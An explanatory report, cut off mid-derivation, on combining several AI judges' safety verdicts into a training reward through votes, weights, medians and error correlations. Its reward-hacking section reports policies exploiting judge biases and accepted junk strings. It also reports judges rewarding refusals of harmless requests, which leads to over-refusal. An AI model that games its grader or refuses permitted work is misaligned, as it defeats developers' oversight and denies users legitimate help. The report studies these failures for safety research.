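# Combining the safety judgements of several AI agents into a training signal, and choosing which agents to combine

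## How judgements by AI agents become a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further on judgements of their output. The model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score it is trained to increase is called the reward.

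The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model, which is called a judge. Some developers use a panel of several judges and merge their verdicts into one reward with a combining rule, such as a majority vote or a mean. When the judges assess whether outputs are safe, this reward affects which requests the policy refuses and which it carries out.

### Human raters, reward models and AI judges

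The best-known early method of turning judgements into a training signal used human judges. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to compare outputs of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new outputs that nobody has compared, so the team trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. They then trained a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the resulting model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

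An AI judge is a general language model that reads an instruction and an output, or a pair of outputs, and returns a verdict, so it needs no initial stock of labels. Training on AI feedback goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). *Constitutional AI* showed a language model two responses to a prompt designed to elicit harm, together with one of 16 written principles, and asked which response fitted the principle better. The model's probabilities for the two options became the label. A reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the policy was then trained against it. Many later systems skip the reward model and feed the judge's verdicts directly into reinforcement learning.

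The plainest reason for moving from human to AI labels is price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human comparison at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents, including the cost of generating the text. For hate speech, which is closer to a safety judgement, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives 8.3 cents for a human label and a tenth of a cent for one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the first paper's tests on helpfulness, AI-labelled data matched or beat human data for the same money at every budget compared, up to $1,000, but its results then levelled off. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models passed the best result from AI labels.

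Training can also require millions of judgements. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run with 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, more than five million in all. A program could grade those answers because mathematics problems have known solutions and code can be tested. There is no answer key for whether an agent should have refused a request, so a developer who wants that many safety judgements has to get them from a model.

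Replacing human graders with AI may also change the typical error. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models a human score as the true value plus random noise that averages to zero, and an AI score as the true value plus a fixed bias, for instance towards long or confident answers. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but not the bias. Human errors can also be systematic, so this model somewhat oversimplifies the difference. Bai and colleagues report that human crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier work rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and that the assistant trained on their labels became evasive. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human ratings. People can therefore share mistakes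 too, but a developer who uses one judge for everything carries that judge's bias into every label.

### False alarms and misses

A safety judgement is a verdict on whether an output would cause or assist harm, given the request. When the system being judged is an agent, which acts through tools such as file access or payments, the verdict also covers its intermediate steps. A false alarm is a safe output judged unsafe, and a miss is an unsafe output judged safe.

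Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One answer gives the warning and another declines to discuss chemicals. If the judge flags the warning, the refusal earns the higher reward, and the policy becomes slightly more likely to refuse similar questions. Over many prompts, false alarms produce over-refusal, defined in Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card as refusing to respond to benign prompts. A miss has the opposite effect. If the judge passes an answer that explains how to break into a neighbour's wifi, that answer scores at least as well as a refusal, and better if the reward also counts helpfulness.

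Training on a judge's verdicts can make a model refuse more often or less often. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained four open-weight models this way and tested them on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. Refusals of harmless tasks rose from 13 to 23 per cent for Qwen3-4B. For Phi-4 they fell from 43 to 19 per cent, but refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94 to 88 per cent. No evidence links these shifts to particular errors by the judge. Training is also noisy, and six identical runs of a third model produced refusal rates on harmless tasks ranging from 8 to 31 per cent.

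### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the reward, including the grader's mistakes. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the grader instead of doing the task better. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε,

where r_true is the real quality of the output, B the judge's biases and ε random noise. Hacking is under way when the average of B rises during training while the average of r_true stays flat or falls.

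To show this happening, eight training runs used a judge with a deliberately added bias, a bonus of 0.5 to its score whenever an output had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of the runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the biased reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. One policy trained on health questions with the self-praise bonus dropped from 42.8 to 36.1 on a health benchmark, whereas training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4. These runs show that a policy can learn to exploit a judge's bias on healthcare and instruction-following tasks, but they don't measure how often unmodified judges have a bias this easy to exploit.

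Training against a reward model has also gone wrong when no one planted a flaw. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run in which the reward from the company's helpfulness reward model rose while the policy's programming performance fell. DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In work on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models became too harsh and padded their replies with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

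An error in the judge harms training only once the policy produces an output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that check mathematics answers and sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The policy almost never wrote such strings on its own, so they first seeded them into it. In each of the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the string with the highest product of the rate at which the starting policy wrote it and the rate at which the judge accepted it. Choosing the string with the highest acceptance rate alone would have given the correct prediction in only six of those runs. By the same logic, a safety judge's misses matter most in training when they are on outputs the policy already tends to produce.

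### One group of outputs, followed to the reward

Agarwal and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A user asks an agent to summarise recent research on sound frequencies as a health therapy. The agent can list and read files, and it can refuse. The policy produces four outputs: a refusal, a general answer from memory, a list of frequency bands from memory, and a summary of a research file it finds. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compares every pair of outputs and picks the safer and more appropriate one or declares a tie. A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and each output's reward is the sum of its scores.

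| Output | vs refusal | vs general answer | vs frequency list | vs file summary | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.63 |
| General answer | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.63 |
| Frequency list | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| File summary | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – | 2.5 | +1.26 |

The last column applies the formula of group relative policy optimization, the algorithm behind both this system and DeepSeek-R1. The advantage of an output is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

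A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

Here the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation about 0.79. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. (The full reward also includes a term for correct formatting and a penalty for length, which the table leaves out.)

The file summary correctly ranks first. The refusal ranks second, even though the request is harmless and the judge was told that an agent should not refuse harmless tasks. The update therefore makes refusing more likely on this prompt and the two harmless answers from memory less likely. The verdicts may reflect a safety concern or only the answers' lack of sources, but the update is the same either way. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as leftover conservatism in the judge.

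In one training run, the judge also favoured whichever output came first in its prompt, choosing it about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers randomise the order, which turns this bias into noise. There is no similar way to randomise a bias towards refusal.

The judge compares pairs of outputs because labelling each one appropriate or inappropriate can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If all four outputs in a group get the same label, every advantage is zero. Comparisons can still separate two acceptable outputs that differ in quality.

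### Where the verdicts of several judges can meet

Suppose two more judges compare the same four outputs, with verdicts invented for this example. Judge 2 follows the instructions strictly, so the refusal loses all three of its comparisons. The file summary beats everything, and the general answer beats the frequency list. Judge 3 also puts the file summary first, but it shares the first judge's leaning, so the refusal beats both answers from memory, which tie with each other.

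| Output | Judge 1 (GPT-4o) | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority on each pair, then row sums | Mean of the three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| General answer | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Frequency list | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| File summary | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.83 |

The group's mean reward is 1.5 in every column. With a majority vote on each pair, the refusal's reward is above that mean, so training encourages refusing (advantage +0.47). With the mean of the three judges' rewards, it is below, so training discourages refusing (−0.21). The same verdicts lead to opposite results because the vote discards Judge 2's dissent on each pair, while the mean gives it a weight of one third. Averaging the verdicts on each pair would give the same result as averaging the rewards, because each reward is a sum of verdicts. With a majority vote, the result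 can depend on the stage at which the judgements are merged.

Judgements can also be merged earlier, by combining the judges' labels for each output. If all three judges accept the other three outputs and only Judge 2 rejects the refusal, a majority vote marks all four as appropriate and the group provides no training signal. If the reward is instead the share of judges who approve, the refusal gets two thirds and the others get 1, so training discourages the refusal. These votes could also be used to train a safety reward model, such as the one DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

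Developers already combine several verdicts on each preference pair, though often from a single model. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 verdicts per pair from one judge and kept the majority verdict. On helpfulness, an average of 92 per cent of the votes agreed with the majority. DeepSeek queried its own model four times per pair, averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a clear difference. Repetition reduces chance variation and the effect of order, but it does not remove a judge's consistent bias, such as a tendency to favour refusal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took its labels from models made by several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Labels can also be combined without a vote. Bai and colleagues sampled one of their 16 principles for each comparison and let the reward model average over them in training, which they found gave more robust scores than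 using a single principle.

### Two decisions

Anyone who builds a panel has to decide how to combine the verdicts and which judges to include. The score formula above shows why the two belong together. For m judges whose rewards a developer averages, the combined score is

r_true + (B_1 + … + B_m)/m + (ε_1 + … + ε_m)/m.

Independent noise and biases that point in different directions shrink as m grows, but a bias shared by all the judges enters the reward in full. In the example, the mean could turn the policy away from refusing only because Judge 2 disagreed with the other two. If Judge 2 had shared their bias, neither the vote nor the mean would have corrected it.

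Several kinds of evidence bear on these decisions. Theorems give conditions under which a group outperforms its members, usually with assumptions about how independent their errors are. Studies on labelled data measure how often real judges err on the same items, and other experiments let judges read one another's opinions before they decide. Training runs are the most direct evidence because they show how a policy responds to the combined reward, but they are also the most expensive and are scarcer. Some developers have also reported on panels they have used in practice. Much of this work uses mathematics, trivia or language-inference tasks, where the right answer is known in advance. Safety judgements often have no such answer, so results from those tasks need a separate check before they can guide the choice of a safety panel.

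## Theory: rules for combining verdicts

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result on combining verdicts dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority of jurors reaches the right decision. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the assumptions behind it. There are two options, exactly one of them correct, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the correct one. Every juror is right with the same probability p, the jurors' choices are independent of one another, and the group decides by simple majority. For an odd number of jurors N, the probability that the majority is right is then

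P_N = Σ C(N, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(N − h), summed over h from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h jurors out of N. If p is above one half, P_N rises as N grows and approaches 1. Three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time give a majority that is right 78.4 per cent of the time, five give 83.7 per cent and eleven give 92.2 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth: the more tosses there are, the likelier it is that most of them come out correct.

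If p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate under the same formula. Three judges who are each right 40 per cent of the time give a majority that is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and five give 31.7 per cent. This matters even for good judges, because a judge with high average accuracy can still be usually wrong on some kinds of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. A safety judge might be right about 90 per cent of all outputs and still flag most harmless answers about household chemicals. On those answers, adding more judges like it makes the majority less accurate.

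Condorcet's requirement of equal accuracy is easier to relax. Grofman and his co-authors report a generalised theorem in which a very large group is almost always right if its members' average accuracy exceeds one half. In a small group, the majority can still be wrong more often than right. In one of their examples, a group of three has one member who is always right and two who are each right 28 per cent of the time. Their average accuracy is 52 per cent, but the majority is right only 48.2 per cent of the time.

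Unless stated otherwise, the rules below assume independence. This is the hardest assumption to defend for AI judges, and the next section covers what happens when it fails.

### Weights for judges of unequal accuracy

Take three independent judges, one right 90 per cent of the time and two right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right in three situations:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441
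- the best judge and exactly one other are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.378
- the best judge is wrong and both others are right: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049

The total is 86.8 per cent, so a developer who replaced the best judge with this panel would lose accuracy. The loss comes entirely from the 13 per cent of outputs on which the two weaker judges outvote the best one, because the best judge is right on 62 per cent of them.

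A weighted vote avoids this loss. To find the best weights, suppose half of all outputs are unsafe and judge i is right with probability p_i on safe and unsafe outputs alike. Once the votes are in, there are two possible explanations. Either the output is unsafe, so the judges who flagged it are right and the others are wrong, or it is safe and the reverse holds. Because the judges are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the odds that the output is unsafe are

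(product of p_i / (1 − p_i) over the judges who flagged it) ÷ (product of p_i / (1 − p_i) over the judges who passed it).

The panel should flag the output when these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the rule becomes a vote in which judge i has the weight

w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i)).

This rule is right at least as often as any other, because it picks the more likely explanation for every possible pattern of votes. The result goes back to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) and Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). In machine learning, the rule is known as the naive Bayes classifier.

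In the example, the best judge has a weight of log 9, or 2.20 in natural logarithms, and each of the others has 0.85. The two weaker judges together have a weight of only 1.69, so they cannot outvote the best judge, and the optimal panel always follows it. Their votes would matter if each were right more than 75 per cent of the time, or if a third judge at 70 per cent joined them, because three judges at 70 per cent have a combined weight of 2.54. That four-judge panel would overrule the best judge only when the other three all disagreed with it, and would be right 91.0 per cent of the time.

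Shapley and Grofman give a case in which weighting beats both simpler rules. Two members are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent. The best member alone is right 90 per cent of the time, a simple majority 87.7 per cent and the weighted vote 92.7 per cent. The two strong members decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the three weak ones decides when they don't. Many other sets of weights would produce the same decisions for this group, but each logarithmic weight depends only on the judge's own accuracy, so a developer need not recalculate the weights when the panel changes. A judge at 50 per cent gets a weight of zero, and one below 50 per cent gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite verdict.

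Safety judges are often better at recognising safe outputs than unsafe ones, or the reverse. *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* (Dietrich, 2006) allows for this by giving each judge two weights, one for a flag and one for a pass. Each weight is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of that vote on an unsafe output divided by its probability on a safe one. If a judge misses 40 per cent of unsafe outputs but flags only 2 per cent of safe ones, its flag has a weight of log(0.60 / 0.02) = 3.40, towards "unsafe", and its pass has a weight of log(0.40 / 0.98) = −0.90, towards "safe". A weight based on a single accuracy figure would be the same size for both votes.

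If judges report probabilities instead of votes, the panel may not need to know their accuracies. Dietrich shows that it can add up log(x_i / (1 − x_i)), where x_i is judge i's probability that the output is unsafe. Suppose half of all outputs are unsafe and two judges each report 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, whereas the mean of the two reports is 80 per cent. This works only if each judge is calibrated (outputs it rates at 80 per cent are unsafe 80 per cent of the time) and the judges draw on separate evidence. Dietrich calls the independence assumption "quite radical". Judges who all read the same output share most of their evidence, so adding up their log-odds counts that evidence several times.

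With plain votes, someone has to estimate each judge's accuracy, and a poor estimate can distort the combined verdict. A judge that gets all 20 of its test items right has an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent and an infinite weight, so it would overrule any number of other judges. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that no rule based on such test results is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For small tests they analyse the milder weight p̂_i − ½, where p̂_i is the share of test items the judge got right. This weight stays finite but cannot take full advantage of one outstanding judge. In the example above it gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the best judge only ties with the other two combined. Another option is to start from a prior belief about accuracy. A uniform prior in effect adds one right and one wrong answer to each judge's record,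 which gives the judge with 20 out of 20 a weight of log 21, about 3.0.

### When false alarms and misses have different costs

The rule so far treats both errors as equally bad and safe and unsafe outputs as equally common. Neither is true for most safety judgements. Failing to flag instructions for a weapon may do far more harm than an unnecessary refusal, and most requests are harmless.

Both facts change the threshold and leave the weights alone. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and r the share of outputs that are unsafe. In this notation, Dietrich's rule for minimising the expected cost is to flag an output when

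sum of log-likelihood ratios > log(F / M) + log((1 − r) / r).

An equivalent rule is to flag an output whenever its probability of being unsafe exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should flag any output with more than a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe.

When the judges are equally good, the threshold is the number of them that must flag an output. The table is for three independent judges that each flag 10 per cent of safe outputs and pass 10 per cent of unsafe ones. The last two columns apply the rates to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe.

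| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms per 1,000 outputs | Misses per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any judge flags | 27.1% | 0.1% | 244 | 0.1 |
| Flag if at least two flag | 2.8% | 2.8% | 25 | 2.8 |
| Flag only if all three flag | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.9 | 27 |

If half the outputs were unsafe, flagging on any single vote would be the best of these rules once a miss was more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. With one output in ten unsafe, a miss must be more than 81 times as bad, because switching from the majority rule to flagging on any vote prevents 2.7 misses but adds 219 false alarms. In training, the added false alarms push the policy towards over-refusal.

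The right threshold can also shift during a training run, because r changes as the policy producing the outputs changes. When one output in ten is unsafe, an output flagged by two agents out of three has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe. If training brings the share down to one in a hundred, that chance falls to about 8 per cent. A rule that suited the start of the run may then punish more safe outputs than unsafe ones.

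Changing the threshold always reduces one type of error and increases the other. Adding judges can reduce both, as long as the judges are independent and better than chance on both kinds of output. With five judges like those in the table, a majority vote has a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 0.9 per cent each. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, a weighted majority, a qualified majority or a single expert's verdict.

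### Estimating error rates without an answer key

All these weights depend on knowing how often each judge errs, but safety judgements often have no known correct answers to check against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the same problem in medicine, where the reliability of patient records had to be estimated when nobody could establish the patient's true condition. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* presents software for the method and applies it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients.

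Their method estimates the true labels and the judges' error rates together. For each judge it uses a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, that gives the chance of each verdict for each true label. With two labels, this comes down to a false alarm rate and a miss rate. The procedure, which the lecture *Annotator Reliability & Label Noise (II)* (2025) sets out in plain terms, runs as follows:

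1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. Treat the current guesses as correct. Count how often each judge departs from them, and how common each label is.
3. Use those rates to calculate, for each item, the probability of each label given the votes it received. This is the weighted vote of the previous sections, with estimated weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item in proportion to its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

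The 90, 70 and 70 per cent judges can illustrate this, with the simplifying assumptions that half the outputs are unsafe and that each judge errs equally often on safe and unsafe outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, all three judges agree on 450. The best judge is outvoted on 130, and each of the others on 210. The best judge therefore agrees with the majority 87 per cent of the time, and the others 79 per cent. These first estimates rank the judges correctly but overstate the accuracy of the weaker two, because a judge's own vote helps to form the majority. One round of steps 3 and 2 changes the estimates to about 85 and 74 per cent. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and further rounds move the estimates gradually towards the true 90 and 70.

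The judges' relative accuracy can be inferred from how often each pair agrees. The best judge agrees with each of the other two on 66 per cent of outputs, while those two agree with each other on only 58 per cent. If the judges err independently, the likeliest explanation is that the first judge is more accurate. This comparison needs at least three judges, because two judges give only one agreement rate, which many pairs of accuracies could produce.

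Independence here means that, once the true label is fixed, knowing whether one judge erred does not help predict whether another did. The method can fail badly without it. Suppose the two weaker judges are copies of one model and always give the same verdict. They form the majority on every output, so step 2 estimates their accuracy at 100 per cent and the best judge's at 66 per cent. Further rounds change nothing, because these estimates already fit the votes perfectly. The panel ends up following a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time and giving no weight to one that is right 90 per cent of the time. A few hundred human-labelled outputs would expose the mistake, so it is worth collecting some even when the method does not require them.

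### Judges that fail outright

A judge can fail in ways other than misjudging an output. It may return text that the scoring program cannot read, refuse to assess an upsetting output, or give every output the top mark. When judges give scores instead of votes, the effect of such a failure depends heavily on the combining rule.

Suppose three judges score an output 8, 8 and 9 for safety. The mean is 8.3 and the median, the middle score, is 8. If the third judge's reply is unreadable and the program records a zero, the mean drops to 5.3 and the median stays at 8. If the program misreads the reply as 9,000, the mean jumps to 3,005 and the median is still 8. An error in one score shifts the mean by the size of the error divided by the number of judges. The median stays within the range of the sound scores as long as fewer than half the scores are bad, such as one out of three or two out of five.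 In statistics, an estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, apply this theory to panels of language models. In their model, judge i gives a score that is correct on average with probability 1 − α_i, and with probability α_i gives a score from any distribution whatever. If μ_i is the average of the bad scores and y the true value, the expected error of the panel's mean is

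(1/N) Σ α_i (μ_i − y).

Adding judges does not bound this error, because for any N, a large enough μ_i cancels the division by N.

Their alternative is the geometric median. When each judge gives several scores, such as correctness and coherence, its verdict is a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the verdicts. For a single score, it is the ordinary median. An algorithm finds it by repeatedly taking a weighted mean in which each verdict's weight is one divided by its distance from the current estimate, so more distant verdicts count less. This has an advantage over taking a separate median for each score because it considers the scores together, and a verdict can be normal on every score but still be an unusual combination.

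The main theorem bounds the error of the geometric median whatever the bad scores are, provided the average α is below one half. The bound grows with the noise in the sound judges' scores and with the number of scores per verdict, and it goes to infinity as α approaches one half. It does not shrink as the panel grows. The bound holds only with some probability, which under the theorem's formula is at most about 31 per cent for three independent judges, even if no scores are bad. The breakdown point is therefore a more useful guarantee for panels of the size used in the experiments.

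In the experiments, 13 open-weight models with 4 to 675 billion parameters scored answers from HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and truthfulness. The results therefore don't concern safety judgements. The researchers formed panels of three, replaced up to half of the individual scores with bad ones, and measured the typical distance between the panel's result and the reference score.

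| Scores put in place of the real ones | Mean compared with geometric median |
|---|---|
| Huge random values far outside the scale | Mean worse by a factor of ten to a thousand |
| Random mixtures of lowest and highest marks | Geometric median better, by about 19% for one panel with 30% of scores replaced |
| All zeros, or the true scores reversed | Within 0.3 points of each other |
| True scores plus moderate random noise | Mean slightly better |
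| None | Geometric median worse by up to 6.4%, typically 0.9% |

The most extreme figures, in the first row, matter little in practice. The largest gap was on HelpSteer 2, where the mean was off by about 4,951 points and the geometric median by 9.2, on a scale from 0 to 4. Both results are useless, and rejecting scores outside the scale would have prevented the problem. When scores must stay on the scale, one of three judges can move the mean by at most a third of the scale's length, which is still enough to change which of several outputs gets the highest reward.

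Real failures were also much less frequent than the highest injected rates. Acharya and colleagues found unreadable replies in 0.6 per cent of cases on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4 per cent on HelpSteer 3, although the smallest model failed in 33 per cent of cases on HelpSteer 3. A developer can detect an unreadable reply and leave it out or ask again, so a median is more useful against failures that look like ordinary scores, such as a judge that gives every output full marks.

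The median has its own drawback in safety work. If two judges score an output 9 and the third scores it 1, the median is 9. That is right if the third judge has malfunctioned but wrong if it is the only one to have noticed a danger, and the scores alone don't show which is the case. A mean would lower the reward to 6.3. Some training systems use the minimum, which would lower it to 1 and is covered in a later section.

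### Verdicts built from several criteria

Safety verdicts often depend on more than one question. For example, three judges might each decide whether a request is dangerous and whether the response fulfils it, with the output counting as unsafe only if both are true.

| | Is the request dangerous? | Does the response fulfil it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Unsafe |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Safe |
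| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Safe |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Safe |

A majority finds the request dangerous, and a majority finds that the response fulfils it. The output is therefore unsafe by the agreed definition, but a majority of the judges call it safe. The majority positions are inconsistent even though every judge is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit popularised this problem as the discursive dilemma. Alabert et al. (2023) distinguish two ways of voting that can give different results here. In premise-based voting, the panel votes on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results. In conclusion-based voting, each judge reaches its own verdict and the panel votes on those verdicts.

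For a definition like this one, where every condition must hold, voting on criteria always flags at least as many outputs. If most judges think that both conditions hold, then most judges must accept each of them, while the table shows that the converse fails. The choice therefore works like a change of threshold. Suppose each of three independent judges answers each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors on the two questions. The panel then makes the following errors:

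| True situation | Error | Voting on criteria | Voting on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, fulfilled | Miss | 19.7% | 29.5% |
| Only one condition holds | False alarm | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Neither condition holds | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.5% |

If the four possible combinations of answers are equally common, voting on criteria gives fewer errors overall than voting on verdicts (9.9 against 10.9 per cent). If only one output in ten is unsafe and the other three combinations are equally common, voting on verdicts gives fewer (7.2 against 7.9 per cent). A developer who considers misses much worse than false alarms would still prefer to vote on criteria.

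The direction reverses when any single violation makes an output unsafe, as with a list of prohibitions. If one judge finds a privacy violation, another finds encouragement of self-harm and a third finds help with fraud, all three call the output unsafe. But a vote on the criteria passes it, because each alleged violation has only one vote. Voting this way protects against judges who each raise a different mistaken objection, but it also ignores the warning when every judge has noticed something wrong and they disagree about what it is.

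Voting on criteria has other advantages. The panel's verdict comes with reasons that a majority supports, and a person checking it can see which finding was decisive. The developer can also give a judge a high weight on the questions it answers well and a low weight on the others. Voting on verdicts, by contrast, can reward a judge for being right by accident. If the request is dangerous and the response does not fulfil it, a judge that is wrong on both questions still reaches the correct verdict, "safe".

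Voting on verdicts makes sense when the criteria are incomplete or the judges do not accept the definition. An output may be harmful in a way that no criterion describes, and a judge asked for an overall verdict can take that into account. Errors in the definition also matter less, because the panel never applies it mechanically.

Replacing majorities with averages does not by itself remove the dilemma. In the first table, one of the three judges calls the output unsafe, so the average verdict is 0.33. But two thirds of the judges answer yes to each question, and multiplying the two shares gives 0.44. The two methods give the same number if the reward is a weighted sum of the criteria with the same weights for every judge. However, a weighted sum lets a good score on one criterion offset a bad score on another, which a developer may not want for a serious safety violation.

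## Theory: what shared errors cost

AI judges often learn from much of the same text, and judges from one developer may share training methods too, so judges tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. Shared mistakes reduce how much each additional judge contributes. They are also harder to detect, because a mistake that every judge makes looks exactly like a correct unanimous verdict.

### The effective number of votes

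Suppose k judges score an output, and each score is the true value plus an error with variance σ². Let r be the error correlation, averaged over all pairs of judges. The variance of the summed errors consists of k variances, each σ², and k(k − 1) covariances, which average rσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by k and its variance by k², so the variance of the panel's mean error is

(kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = σ² · (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

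For independent judges this would be σ²/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose mean would be as precise as the panel's:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is positive, this number approaches 1/r as the panel grows and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation r | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
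| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from three judges to a hundred adds the equivalent of less than half an independent vote. The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish described it in 1965 as the design effect. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies it to the scores of AI judges.

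Adding a judge can lower the effective number of judges. If a developer has two independent judges and adds a near-copy of the first, one pair has a correlation of almost 1 and the other two pairs have 0. The average correlation r is then about one third, and the effective number falls from 2 to 1.8 because the mean gives two thirds of the weight to the first judge and its near-copy. Afrin and Shihab note that a developer who knows the covariances can choose weights that minimise the variance. Here those weights would split one judge's share between the two near-identical judges and bring the effective number back to about 2.

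For votes, the effective number is only a rough guide to how often the majority is wrong. Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.25 between every pair, which gives 2 effective votes. If all three err together on 8 per cent of outputs and no more than one errs on any of the rest, the majority is wrong 8 per cent of the time. But the same accuracies and correlations also fit judges who never all err together, while exactly two of them err on 24 per cent of outputs. The majority is then wrong 24 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for each judge alone. Chen (2026) proves more generally, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, that with three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together.

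### An error floor for very large panels

To calculate how well a majority vote can do, one therefore needs a model of how the errors fit together. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a Gaussian copula, which builds correlated events out of correlated normal variables. Each judge j has a hidden score for each item,

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j,

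where U and ξ_j are independent standard normal variables. All judges share U, which represents how easy the item is, and ξ_j belongs to judge j alone. The judge errs when Z_j falls below a threshold τ. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores of two judges.

Let a be each judge's accuracy and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. To make each judge err with probability 1 − a, the threshold must be τ = Φ⁻¹(1 − a). The error of an unlimited panel then follows in three steps:

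1. Fix the value of U. Only the judges' separate ξ_j still vary, so the judges err independently, each with probability p(U) = Φ((τ − √ρ · U) / √(1 − ρ)).
2. In an unlimited panel, the share of judges who err equals this probability. The majority is therefore wrong whenever p(U) exceeds one half.
3. This happens when U is below τ/√ρ. Since U is a standard normal variable, the probability is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ).

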